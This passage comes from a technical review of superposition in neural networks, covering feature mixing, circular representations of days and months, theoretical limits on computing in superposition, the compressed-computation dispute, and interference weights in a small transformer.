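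Mixing can also be an accident of initialisation. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on models that have at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights can push two features towards the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activations can then keep them there. A rough calculation shows why spare width does not prevent this. If each of *d* features settled on one of *m* neurons at random, the expected number of pairs sharing a neuron would be

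$$\frac{d(d-1)}{2m},$$

which is about 5 for 100 features and 1,000 neurons. Doubling the width would only halve it. Lecomte and colleagues proved their results for simplified models and saw the effect in trained ones, but how much of the mixing in large language models comes from this is unknown.

Some apparent mixing comes from the way researchers measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that a neuron may seem to respond to two concepts because one word names both. A neuron that is active for river banks and savings banks may just detect the word "bank". In *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), a neuron counts as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. On film reviews classed as positive or negative, the overlap in GPT-2 was above 60%. Two random selections of that size would overlap by 30%, and the two classes of review share most of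 their subject matter.

### Correlated features that share to mutual benefit

So far, overlap has been a cost that a network accepts to store more features. For features that occur together, it can be a benefit. Take two features that always have the same value, and store both in one dimension with weight 0.71. The readout of the first is

$$0.71 \times (0.71 f_1 + 0.71 f_2) = 0.5 f_1 + 0.5 f_2,$$

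which equals $f_1$ exactly. Half of the correct answer comes from interference. These are the weights that McGrath found mixing up two independent features, so whether the overlap does harm depends entirely on the data.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, work out the general case for linear networks. The interference in the readout of feature $i$ is

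$$(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2)\, f_i - \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the reconstruction error. If the *d* features vary in only *m* independent ways, the best linear weights make $\varepsilon_i$ zero, and the interference supplies exactly the part of the signal that a short feature direction leaves out. The earlier limit of $m/d$ on what a linear readout can recover does not apply, because it assumed uncorrelated features.

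To test whether networks use this on real text, Prieto and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders to record which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. The features are the words, so their true values are known. With 800 dimensions and a fairly lenient recovery threshold of 0.5, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, and a nonlinear decoder could recover another 4,073 that the linear one could not. That is nearly six recoverable features per dimension on data with realistic correlations. The network is an autoencoder, however, not a language model.

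The word "Beatles" shows both effects of overlap. The network hardly reconstructs the word when it appears alone, but in real passages its $R^2$ is above 0.5, and the surrounding words improve the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contain it. When related words appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal. Removing all this overlap as noise would make the reconstruction worse, but the same overlap could cause errors on text that breaks the usual associations.

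Prieto and colleagues find that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, encourages this kind of sharing, whereas Liu and colleagues find that it reduces superposition. The two groups measure different things. Liu and colleagues count a feature as stored if its direction is longer than 1/2. In the purely linear solution that Prieto and colleagues describe, the squared lengths add up to *m*, so the directions for 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions would typically be about 0.3 long. Most of the words would not count as stored, even if a decoder could recover them from the words around them. Liu and colleagues use independent features, for which a short direction does mean that the feature is poorly stored.

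### Circles for days and months

All of these accounts give each feature a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need more than one. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. To find candidates, they grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and looked at the activations each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did the months.

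Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the 144 month questions correctly and Mistral 7B answered 125. When they moved the representation of the starting day or month to another point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average, the answer shifted almost as much as if they had replaced the whole layer. This worked in the early layers, before the models copy the information to the end of the prompt.

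A circle lies in a plane, so it is consistent with the idea that layers add up their features, but it affects how many features we count. Seven days in a plane could be seven features in two dimensions, which is superposition, or one two-dimensional feature, which is not. The dictionary evidence has the same ambiguity. If an autoencoder had only two directions for a circle, it would need both for nearly every point, which its sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues therefore expect it to learn many directions around the circle. Some of the millions of directions in Claude 3 Sonnet may be pieces of fewer, multi-dimensional features.

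Could ordinary one-dimensional features form a circle just because they are correlated? In the word autoencoder they do. January occurs with December and February more often than with August, and the directions for the twelve months form a circle although each month is a separate input. A linear decoder recovers them with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove a general version for simple word embeddings. If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, the main coordinates of month $x$ are proportional to

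$$\cos\frac{2\pi x}{12} \quad \text{and} \quad \sin\frac{2\pi x}{12},$$

which trace a circle, with faster waves in the remaining coordinates. The circle survived, at moderate embedding widths, even when they deleted every sentence that mentions two months. Many other words vary with the season, and their co-occurrence with the months is enough to put the months in order.

Such shapes can also arise without correlation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no two were correlated. The network still learned a map. Linear probes on its embeddings predicted the coordinates of cities left out of the probes' training with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The intact network's accuracy was 98%. It fell to 93% when only the map's dimensions were kept and to 22% when they were removed. Here the network represents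 the coordinates because it uses them in its computation, and the shape is not a sign of superposition.

The month circle in language models seems to be a weaker example of this than the first experiments suggested. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converting 14 to February. The addition happens in layer 18, several layers before a circle for the answer appears. When they copied the relevant activations from month questions into plain addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never named a month. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which showed that the circle carries the starting month but did not show that the model adds by moving around it. The addition uses other circular representations,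 with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so multi-dimensional features remain part of the explanation.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the representation towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a push of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. After they removed the shift common to all seven days, activations from ordinary web text also formed seven clusters. The evidence therefore fits seven separate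 weekday features, arranged by the statistics of language, better than one continuous quantity. Weekdays are already discrete, however, so the result may not carry over to colours or locations.

### Observations that separate the accounts

A polysemantic neuron is compatible with every one of these accounts. Telling them apart takes measurements on the features themselves.

| Observation | What it supports |
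|---|---|
| The feature directions are at right angles | A rotated code, without superposition |
| One decoder recovers more than *m* separate features on new inputs | Superposition |
| Features share neurons although the layer is wide enough for all, and different ones share after retraining from new starting weights | An accident of initialisation |
| The network recovers a feature better among its usual companions than alone | Sharing between correlated features |
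| Points between the known values occur in ordinary inputs and change behaviour to match | A continuous, multi-dimensional feature |

More than one row can apply to the same layer, as in the word autoencoder. Varying the layer's width helps distinguish sharing caused by a shortage of dimensions from accidental sharing. When Prieto and colleagues trained networks on twelve correlated features, the overlap disappeared as the width reached twelve, whereas accidental sharing should decline only gradually as the layer widens.

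All five tests require the feature directions, which in a language model come from the analyst's own tools. The strongest test, whether there are more separate features than dimensions, gives a clear result in toy models and in the word autoencoder. In the middle layers of large language models, many more directions than dimensions have a recognisable meaning. Superposition is still the best explanation for this, but nobody has yet shown how many of those directions are separate features.

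## Computing with superposed features

The widths worked out so far are for storing features and reading them back, but a network also has to compute new features from old ones. If one feature represents "this text is French" and another represents "this text is a recipe", a later layer may need a feature that is active only for French recipes. No linear readout can produce it exactly, because in a linear sum each feature contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present. The layer needs a nonlinear step, and each neuron supplies only one. Computation in superposition means computing more of these nonlinear functions than the layer has neurons.

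Interference is also a bigger problem when a network computes with superposed features. An error in a readout does no further harm if nothing else depends on it, but if the next layer computes a new feature from that readout, the error carries into the new feature and then into the layer after that.

### The AND of every pair

Take *d* features that are each 0 or 1, with at most *k* of them equal to 1. The task is to compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 only if both features are 1. A single neuron can do this for one pair, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1)$ gives the right answer in all four cases. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that far fewer neurons are enough when the features are sparse.

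In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset $S$ of the features. Every feature enters a given neuron with weight 1 with some probability *q*, and with weight 0 otherwise. All neurons have a bias of −1, so the output of a neuron is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} f_i - 1\Big),$$

which is zero unless at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of two particular features, one averages the outputs of all the neurons that read both. There are about $mq^2$ of them, and each also serves every other pair in its subset.

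With 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and *q* = 0.05, about 25 neurons read each pair of features, and each neuron reads about 1,200 pairs. Suppose only features A, B and C are active. The readouts, averaged over the random choice of subsets, are as follows.

| Pair | Correct value | Average readout | Where the error comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.05 | A few of the neurons also read C |
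| A and D | 0 | 0.10 | A few of the neurons also read B or C |
| D and E | 0 | 0.007 | Very few of the neurons read two of A, B and C |

Some pairs will by chance share more neurons than average with the wrong features. To cover these pairs too, Hänni and colleagues set *q* to $\log^2 d / \sqrt{m}$. The error then shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$, and for a fixed *k*, a width of order $\log^8 d / \varepsilon^2$ keeps every readout within $\varepsilon$ of the correct value on every allowed input.

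This width is tiny for extremely large *d*, but not for realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that $\log_2^8 d$ is about 25 billion for a million features. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the unstated constant is 1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, which is more than the 500 billion needed to give each pair its own neuron.

So far, each feature has had its own input. If the inputs are in superposition, the layer has to work from approximate readouts, and each neuron adds up the readout errors of all the features in its subset, including the inactive ones. In Hänni and colleagues' theorem for a single layer, the necessary width is about $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their abstract gives a larger figure, $d^{2/3}$, which is the exponent in their proofs when the results must be accurate enough for further layers to use.

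Requiring a small error on every input is stricter than the usual test for a linear feature, which requires only that some threshold on a readout separate the active cases from the inactive ones. Hänni and colleagues show that the usual test is too weak for computation. Two features can both pass it even when no MLP layer, however wide, can produce an output in which their AND also passes, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the threshold.

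### Why computing needs more room than storing

A layer can store exponentially many features when the number of active features is fixed, but *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that it cannot compute nearly as many.

Their argument counts tasks. Suppose a network should be able to rearrange 1,000 features into any order, with its parameters determining which. There are 1000! possible orders, and each needs its own setting of the parameters, so the parameters must hold at least $\log_2(1000!)$ bits, or about 8,530. If each weight holds one bit, a single square weight matrix needs at least 93 rows to hold that many. The same kind of count applies to a network that can be set to compute any ordered list of $d'$ pairwise ANDs. It needs at least order $d' \log d'$ bits, so its width must be at least of order

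$$m \geq \sqrt{d' \log d'}.$$

Turned around, a layer with *m* neurons can compute at most order $m^2 / \log m$ features.

The bound holds for any activation function, even if the network gets a fixed share of the test inputs wrong, as long as that share is below half. Converting the bound from bits to neurons assumes a constant number of layers and a constant number of bits per weight. Most importantly, the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in the family, not to a network built for one fixed task. The $\sqrt{d}$ width for all pairs is therefore consistent with the bound, even though it is below the bound for $d' = d(d-1)/2$ outputs. As Shi and colleagues explain, the all-pairs task is a single function, so the parameters don't have to record which ANDs to compute.

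Adler and Shavit also describe a network whose width, of order $\sqrt{d'} \log d'$, is close to their limit. For features that affect few outputs, they assign a random set of neurons to each *output* and route both of that output's inputs there. For features that affect many outputs, they assign the neurons to the inputs, as in the construction above. Thresholds restore exact zeros and ones, so these layers can be stacked without accumulating error. The basic version allows only two active inputs. Allowing *k* of them multiplies the width by a factor of order $k 2^k \log d$, and for ten active inputs $k 2^k$ is 10,240.

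### Error growth and correction across layers

Without thresholds or something like them, a layer passes its errors on to the next, which can amplify them. Hänni and colleagues deal with this by putting a correction layer after each layer of ANDs.

The correction layer reads every feature approximately and writes it in a new code. In that code, each feature adds either 1 or −1 to each of about $\sqrt{m/k}$ randomly chosen neurons, so without noise every neuron would hold a whole number. A staircase function, built from several ReLUs, rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. This removes the noise completely wherever it is below 1/3.

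The exponent 2/3 follows from that limit. Each neuron belongs to the codes of about $d/\sqrt{mk}$ features, nearly all of them inactive, and every one contributes a readout error of about $\varepsilon$ with a random sign. The total noise on the neuron is then about

$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\frac{d}{\sqrt{mk}}}.$$

For nearly orthogonal directions, $\varepsilon$ is around $1/\sqrt{m}$. With only a few active features, the noise is about $\sqrt{d}/m^{3/4}$, which is small only if *m* is larger than about $d^{2/3}$. For a million features, the typical noise is about 1 with 10,000 neurons, far too much to remove by rounding, and about 0.18 with 100,000 neurons. Even then, the noise on some neurons would exceed 1/3, which is one reason for the extra logarithmic factors in the theorem. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) also attributes this scale to how much noise the correction step can tolerate.

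Rounding can also fail if three or more active features share a neuron and their sum falls outside the staircase. Random signs and sparse codes keep the effect of these collisions small. The new code has its own overlaps, so correction leaves a readout error of about $\sqrt{k/m}$. As long as the noise never crosses the limit, the error returns to that level after every correction, regardless of how many layers came before.

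A network of width about $d^{2/3} k^2$ can compute a Boolean circuit with *d* gates per layer by alternating the two kinds of layer. It uses twice as many layers as the circuit has. This works for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which at most *k* values are active at every step. Shi and colleagues describe the published argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

### Packing small networks into a large one

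Most circuits in a real network are probably more complex than an AND. Bushnaq and Mendel, in *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), consider packing many small neural networks into one large one, with only a few of them active on any input. They conclude that the number that fits is limited by their total number of parameters, not neurons. If each of *T* small networks has *n* neurons per layer, together they have $Tn^2$ weights per layer. A large network with *m* neurons per layer has $m^2$, so *T* can be at most about $m^2/n^2$. For *m* = 1,000 and *n* = 4, that is 62,500 small networks, compared with 250 if no two shared neurons.

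The original calculation was right for one layer but underestimated how fast the noise grows over several, as a commenter on the post pointed out. A corrected construction from 2025 copies each neuron of a small network onto several neurons of the large network and reads a value back by averaging the copies. It places the copies so that any two neurons from different small networks share at most one neuron of the large network. The limit is still quadratic, apart from logarithmic factors and a division by up to $k^2$, where *k* is now the number of active small networks.

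In the first layer, the active networks leak a signal of about $\sqrt{kn/m}$ into the inactive ones that share neurons with them. The weights of an inactive network are still present, however, so in the next layer they pass the leaked signal on, and part of it returns to the active networks as noise. After $\ell$ layers, this noise is about

$$\sqrt{(\ell - 1)\,\frac{k\,T n^2}{m^2}}.$$

It is zero for $\ell = 1$, so an experiment with a single layer will miss what later becomes the largest error.

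The error grows this slowly only if neurons that serve no active network stay off, since a ReLU with a negative input blocks the noise. If these neurons all let noise through, each layer would multiply the error by about $\sqrt{Tn/m}$. This factor is more than 1 whenever the small networks have more neurons in total than the large one, which is when packing them is useful.

The corrected construction was tested in a network 1,000 neurons wide, with weights set by hand. It held 557 small networks with four neurons per layer, which together had about 2.2 times as many neurons per layer as the large network. Each small network had to rotate a two-dimensional vector by its own angle in every layer, but only while an on-off signal was on. With one small network active, the average error stayed below that of guessing the mean for four of the five rotations. With two or three active, it did so for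 three. However, all 557 networks beat guessing for only two rotations with one active, and for only one rotation with two active. With three active, at least one network failed on the first rotation.

The failures spread because idle neurons switched on by noise let through more noise, which switched on others. The theory predicted the errors well only when $Tn^2/m^2$ was below about 0.004, but in the main test it was 0.009. At the tested width, 0.004 corresponds to 250 small networks, the same number that would fit without sharing. If the same threshold applied to a network ten times as wide, it would allow 25,000 small networks where 2,500 would fit separately. Sharing therefore probably has an advantage only in networks much wider than the one tested.

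Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025) gives a construction that packs small networks together without error, but only one of them can be active at a time. The quadratic limits assume that the small networks are independent. Two look-ups that both return "Paris" could share most of their neurons without causing confusion, so a real model might store many more facts than these limits suggest.

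### Signs of error correction in language models

If language models clean up noise as these constructions do, a small disturbance to their activations should fade over the following layers. It should fade less if it points along a feature direction, because the model has to preserve features. Hänni and colleagues cite weak evidence of the fading in GPT-2. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested both predictions in six open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

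They rotated the activations in an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured how much the second-to-last layer changed. Small rotations had little effect. They then found the angle at which the change passed a set threshold, for two directions separately and for mixtures of the two. If $x$ and $y$ are the two parts of a mixture, each divided by the amount needed when that direction is used alone, the results fit a curve of the form

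$$x^r + y^r = 1.$$

An exponent of 2 would mean that the model responds the same way to the pure directions and their mixtures, after adjusting for their different sensitivities. Directions found by contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", gave exponents of about 2.3. Directions from sparse autoencoders gave a smaller exponent, still above 2, and random directions gave about 2. An exponent above 2 matters because a response with an exponent of 2 cannot single out more directions than the layer has dimensions.

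The effect is small. With an exponent of 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push about 5% larger than either direction needs alone. The result agrees with a prediction of the theory in models that nobody designed to satisfy it. However, it doesn't show how many functions those models compute, or whether they compute more functions than they have neurons.

### The compressed-computation dispute

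In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. The network seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. They had built it as a test case for parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts.

The obvious way to do this with too few neurons is to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the rest. An active input takes a random value between −1 and 1, so ignoring it has an average squared error of

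$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} \mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2\, dx = \frac{1}{6} \approx 0.1667.$$

This naive solution has no error on half of the 100 features, and its loss averaged over all 100 is 0.0833. The trained network had a lower loss, which looked like computation in superposition.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to the network's architecture. The network wrote its inputs into a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along fixed random directions, let the 50 neurons add their output, and read the result back along the same directions. Its target was $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The stream was supposed to carry $x$ through unchanged, leaving only the ReLUs to the neurons. But random directions overlap slightly, so each input came back with small amounts of the others mixed in. If the columns of $W_E$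 are the random directions, the neurons were in effect training on the labels

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^{\top} W_E.$$

The mixing matrix $M$ was an accident of the design. Its entries are small, typically around 0.03, but there are nearly 10,000 of them.

Bhagat and colleagues trained an equivalent network without the stream so they could choose $M$ freely. With $M$ set to zero and sparse inputs, the network no longer beat the naive loss of 0.0833. When they continued training a network on clean labels after it had trained with the mixing, its loss quickly returned to the naive level. The mixing therefore did more than help training find a solution that would also work on clean labels. Replacing the original $M$ with a random matrix produced a similar gain, which increased with the size of the entries up to about 0.03 and then declined. The input and output weights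 of the 50 neurons also lay mostly in the space spanned by the 50 directions that $M$ amplifies most.

The comparison with 0.0833 was also unfair, since that figure is the naive loss for clean labels only. Bhagat and colleagues did not calculate the naive loss for mixed labels. They also did not fully explain the trained network. Weights they derived from $M$ alone beat the naive loss and followed the same general pattern, but didn't match the trained network's performance. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single training runs. Still, the return to the naive loss on clean labels is hard to reconcile with the original claim.

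In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later removed the mixing from the same task and confirmed that training on squared error still led to the naive solution. When they trained on the fourth power of the error instead, the network likely did compute in superposition.

The higher power favours sharing because it gives large errors more weight. Suppose two features compete for one neuron. If the network handles one perfectly and ignores the other, the errors are 0 and, say, 1. If the features share the neuron, both have some error *e*. Under squared error, sharing is better when $2e^2 < 1$, so *e* must be below 0.71. Under the fourth power, it is better when $2e^4 < 1$, so *e* can be as high as 0.84.

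With the new loss, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well, and the naive solution's loss was 28 times as high. Every other exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. When they moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another feature that used equally many, the network's largest output always switched to the second feature. For an active feature, the network returned only about 81% of the correct value. They attribute the shortfall to interference, because shrinking all the outputs also shrinks the false signals that reach inactive features.

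Once the neurons of each feature are known, three numbers describe most of the mechanism: a weight for those neurons, a weight for all the others, and a scale for the output. A network rebuilt from these numbers has a loss 13% higher than the original network's. Letting the individual input weights vary reduces the excess to 5%, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do not fully understand what the variation is for. Some of the loss remains unexplained even though the task is known, the network has only 50 neurons, and the explanation is well tested.

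### What training has been shown to produce

The trained network shares neurons in much the same way as the sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues designed, so gradient descent can find computation in superposition. But on this task it did so only with an unusual loss, whereas the loss normally used to train language models penalizes giving the correct token a low probability. The network also has only one layer, so training did not have to limit the noise that builds up between layers.

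Adler and Shavit report that later work found their method of assigning neurons to outputs in small networks trained in the ordinary way. Shi and colleagues specify that these were two-layer networks trained on sparse ANDs. However, trained solutions need not look like the designed ones. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that the theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights, whereas it studies dense circuits in a toy version of the pairwise AND task. An analyst who looked only for sparse codes could miss such dense circuits.

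Researchers can also easily find computation that the network does not use. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND available to a linear readout. The readout for a pair of features adds the activations of neurons on which the two features have weights of the same sign and subtracts the activations of those on which the signs differ. The two groups cancel on average when only one feature is active, but when both are active, the same-sign group has the larger total and the result is positive. These ANDs are available without any training, and later layers need not use them.

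A linear probe that finds "French and a recipe" in a language model's activations may therefore have found a by-product of mixing the two features. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why probes on language models can recover arbitrary logical combinations of concepts, and they advise similar caution about features from sparse autoencoders. To show that the model uses such a combination, an analyst has to change it and check whether the later computation changes.

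## Interference in the weights between features

Suppose an analyst knew the exact direction of every feature in a network, so that no recovery error was left. The analyst would still have to work out how the features affect one another. The network's own matrices seem to give the answer. If feature $i$ writes to the residual stream along the direction $w_i$, and a later feature $j$ reads from the stream along $v_j$, the connection between them is

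$$V_{ji} = v_j \cdot w_i.$$

This number is a virtual weight, the effective connection between two features once the matrices between them are multiplied out. Virtual weights do not depend on the input, so a full table of them would describe a circuit in every context, but many of the largest entries serve no purpose.

### Why useless connections appear

Every connection passes through the stream, so the table's rank is at most *m*, as it is for the readouts of a single layer. Even a simple circuit can need a higher rank. A circuit that passes on 100 features unchanged needs a table of rank 100, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. If the stream has 20 dimensions, every table it can produce differs from this one by a total squared error of at least 80. The error comes from diagonal entries that are too small and from nonzero entries where there should be zeros.

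The earlier example of two features in one dimension is small enough to show all the weights. With $W = [1, -1]$, the table is

$$U = W^{\top} W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All four weights are the same size. Suppose each feature is active with probability $p = 0.1$. Setting the top-left weight to zero raises the expected squared error by $p - p^2$, or 0.09, because the network can no longer reconstruct the first feature. Setting the top-right weight to zero lowers the error by $p^2$, or 0.01, because the second feature no longer cancels the first when both are active. The top-right weight is an interference weight, which exists only because the features share a dimension.

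The analyst can remove it only on paper. The corrected table has rank 2, so no network with a single dimension could produce it.

### Two definitions of an interference weight

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported the first signs of interference weights in a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer transformer, then calculated how strongly each feature raised or lowered the score of each output token. For some features, such as one for base64 (a way of writing data as text), the weights that made sense overlapped in size with those that did not, so ignoring the small weights would not have separated the two.

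To reproduce this where the right answer is known, Olah and colleagues returned to the ReLU toy model and treated it as a set of connections between features. Its output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(Ux + b)$ with $U = W^{\top}W$, so it can be seen as 100 tiny circuits that each copy one feature, packed into 20 dimensions. Each feature was active 2% of the time. The researchers stopped training early because the partly trained network looked more like the language model.

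They propose two definitions of interference. One compares the observed weights with ideal weights, roughly those the network would have if it could set every connection separately:

$$U = U_{\text{ideal}} + U_{\text{interference}}.$$

The other looks at what happens to the loss $L$ when a single weight is set to zero:

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(U \text{ with } U_{ij} = 0) - L(U).$$

If $\Delta L$ is clearly positive, the weight is real. If it is close to zero or negative, the weight is interference.

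The definitions can disagree. Suppose the ideal weight is 1 and the network has shrunk it to 0.7. The ideal-weight definition counts the difference of −0.3 as interference, while the loss definition counts the whole 0.7 as a real weight. The disagreement is larger for correlated features, between which Prieto and colleagues found helpful overlap. The ideal-weight definition treats this overlap entirely as interference because the ideal table has zeros off the diagonal. The loss definition counts it as real because removing it would make the readouts worse.

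Writing the weights as a sum also suggests that the weights of superposed circuits add, which Olah and colleagues have come to doubt. Suppose the network has to double two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but if the two circuits' weights added, the shared weight would be 4. Compressed sensing might otherwise recover the original weights from the compressed ones, but it requires the compression to be linear, and in this example it is not.

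### Training the same network twice

Interference weights depend on how the features happen to be arranged, so a network trained from a different random start might have different ones. Olah and colleagues trained a second toy network with a new random seed and plotted each weight against its counterpart in the first. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more structured but still did not match. Josh Batson had earlier found a similar pattern when comparing the output weights of two language models.

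This test works only if interference varies from one training run to the next. The toy features were independent, so their arrangement was largely left to chance. Correlations in real data can push every network towards the same arrangement. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found that small classifiers with controlled superposition develop similar interference patterns when trained on similar data. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues) reports that polysemantic structure also carries over between language models with different architectures and training. A weight that differs between two runs is therefore probably interference, but one that matches may be interference or part of a circuit.

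### Cheaper ways to find them

Both definitions become impractical in a large model. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections, and testing them by ablation would mean measuring the loss again for each one. Olah and colleagues therefore tried four scores that take less compute on a harder toy model.

The harder model has to learn $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$, with 128 inputs and 128 outputs connected through 16 dimensions. The matrix $A$ is zero except within eight blocks of 16 features, where a tenth of the entries are nonzero. This gives about 200 intended connections among 16,384 virtual weights. Real and interference weights overlap in size, as they do in the language model, but Olah and colleagues could not find a version that still showed this overlap when fully trained.

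| Score | How to calculate it for the weight from $x_j$ to $y_i$ | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | $U_{ij}$ | Real weights may be larger |
| Coactivation frequency | How often $x_j$ and $y_i$ are both active | Real weights may be in use more often |
| Expected attribution | $U_{ij}$ times the average of $x_j$, counted as 0 whenever $y_i$ is inactive | Real weights may have larger average effects |
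| Target-weighted attribution | $U_{ij}$ times the average of $y_i x_j$, divided by the average of $y_i$ | Real weights may matter most when the target is strongly active |

Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The scores looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total loss reduction they captured than by how many real weights they found. Loss reduction is the better test for most purposes, since missing a few unimportant weights does little harm.

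Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt this model in *Matryoshka Attribution*, changing only the matrix that compresses the inputs, which they kept fixed at random values. They compared the four scores with two kinds of method that need more compute. One averages the gradient of the loss over partial removals of the weights, and the other learns a ranking of the weights by training directly on the loss. Both did far better than the four scores, even on the tests that Olah and colleagues had used.

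Arora and colleagues also object to removing one weight at a time, because weights can interact. If two connections can substitute for each other, removing either one may have little effect, although removing both would do damage. The researchers prefer to keep only the top-ranked weights, remove all the rest together and measure the loss. The learned ranking did best on this test. At some cutoffs the network even did better than with all its weights, as expected if the ranking put the harmful ones last. It is unclear whether such methods could handle trillions of connections.

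### Interference weights in a trained transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson looked for these weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream, trained on ordinary text and code. They described the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out the remaining matrices to get virtual weights. There are 5,120 inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions) and 4,096 output logits. The virtual weights fall into six families.

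| Connection | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Input to logit, directly | 21 million |
| Input to feature, directly | 21 million |
| Feature to logit | 17 million |
| Input to logit, through each of four attention heads | 84 million |
| Input to feature, through each of four attention heads | 84 million |
| Input to input, determining where each head attends | 105 million |

The total is about 331 million, over 100 times the original model's 2.9 million parameters. The numbers in the table all come from those parameters, so they cannot vary independently.

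One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which appears in the titles of some scientific papers in the training data. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The attention heads most strongly support "ely" and the MLP most strongly supports "ATION", which are also wrong. The model still predicts "E" because every path supports it fairly strongly, while the support for each wrong token is outweighed by the other paths.

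The weight from "IN" to "utions" is good evidence of interference because it involves no transcoder. Tokens and logits are known exactly, so the odd connection cannot result from an error in the analyst's features.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues give each weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. If $a$ lists the amounts that the weight adds to the logits, and $P$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token, then

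$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(a)\big].$$

This approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. The formula uses a variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Many weights add to only one logit. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to token $j$, the formula becomes

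$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2 P_j (1 - P_j)\big].$$

A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it points to a token that is never likely when the source is active. For example, two sources might each be active, at strength 1, on 1% of tokens. If one has a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.0001 and the other has a weight of 0.5 to a token with probability 0.3, the smaller weight is about 130 times as effective.

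Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, which is the $\Delta L$ of the toy study. For weights that add to one logit, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1 - P_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s w\, \mathbf{1}_j\Big],$$

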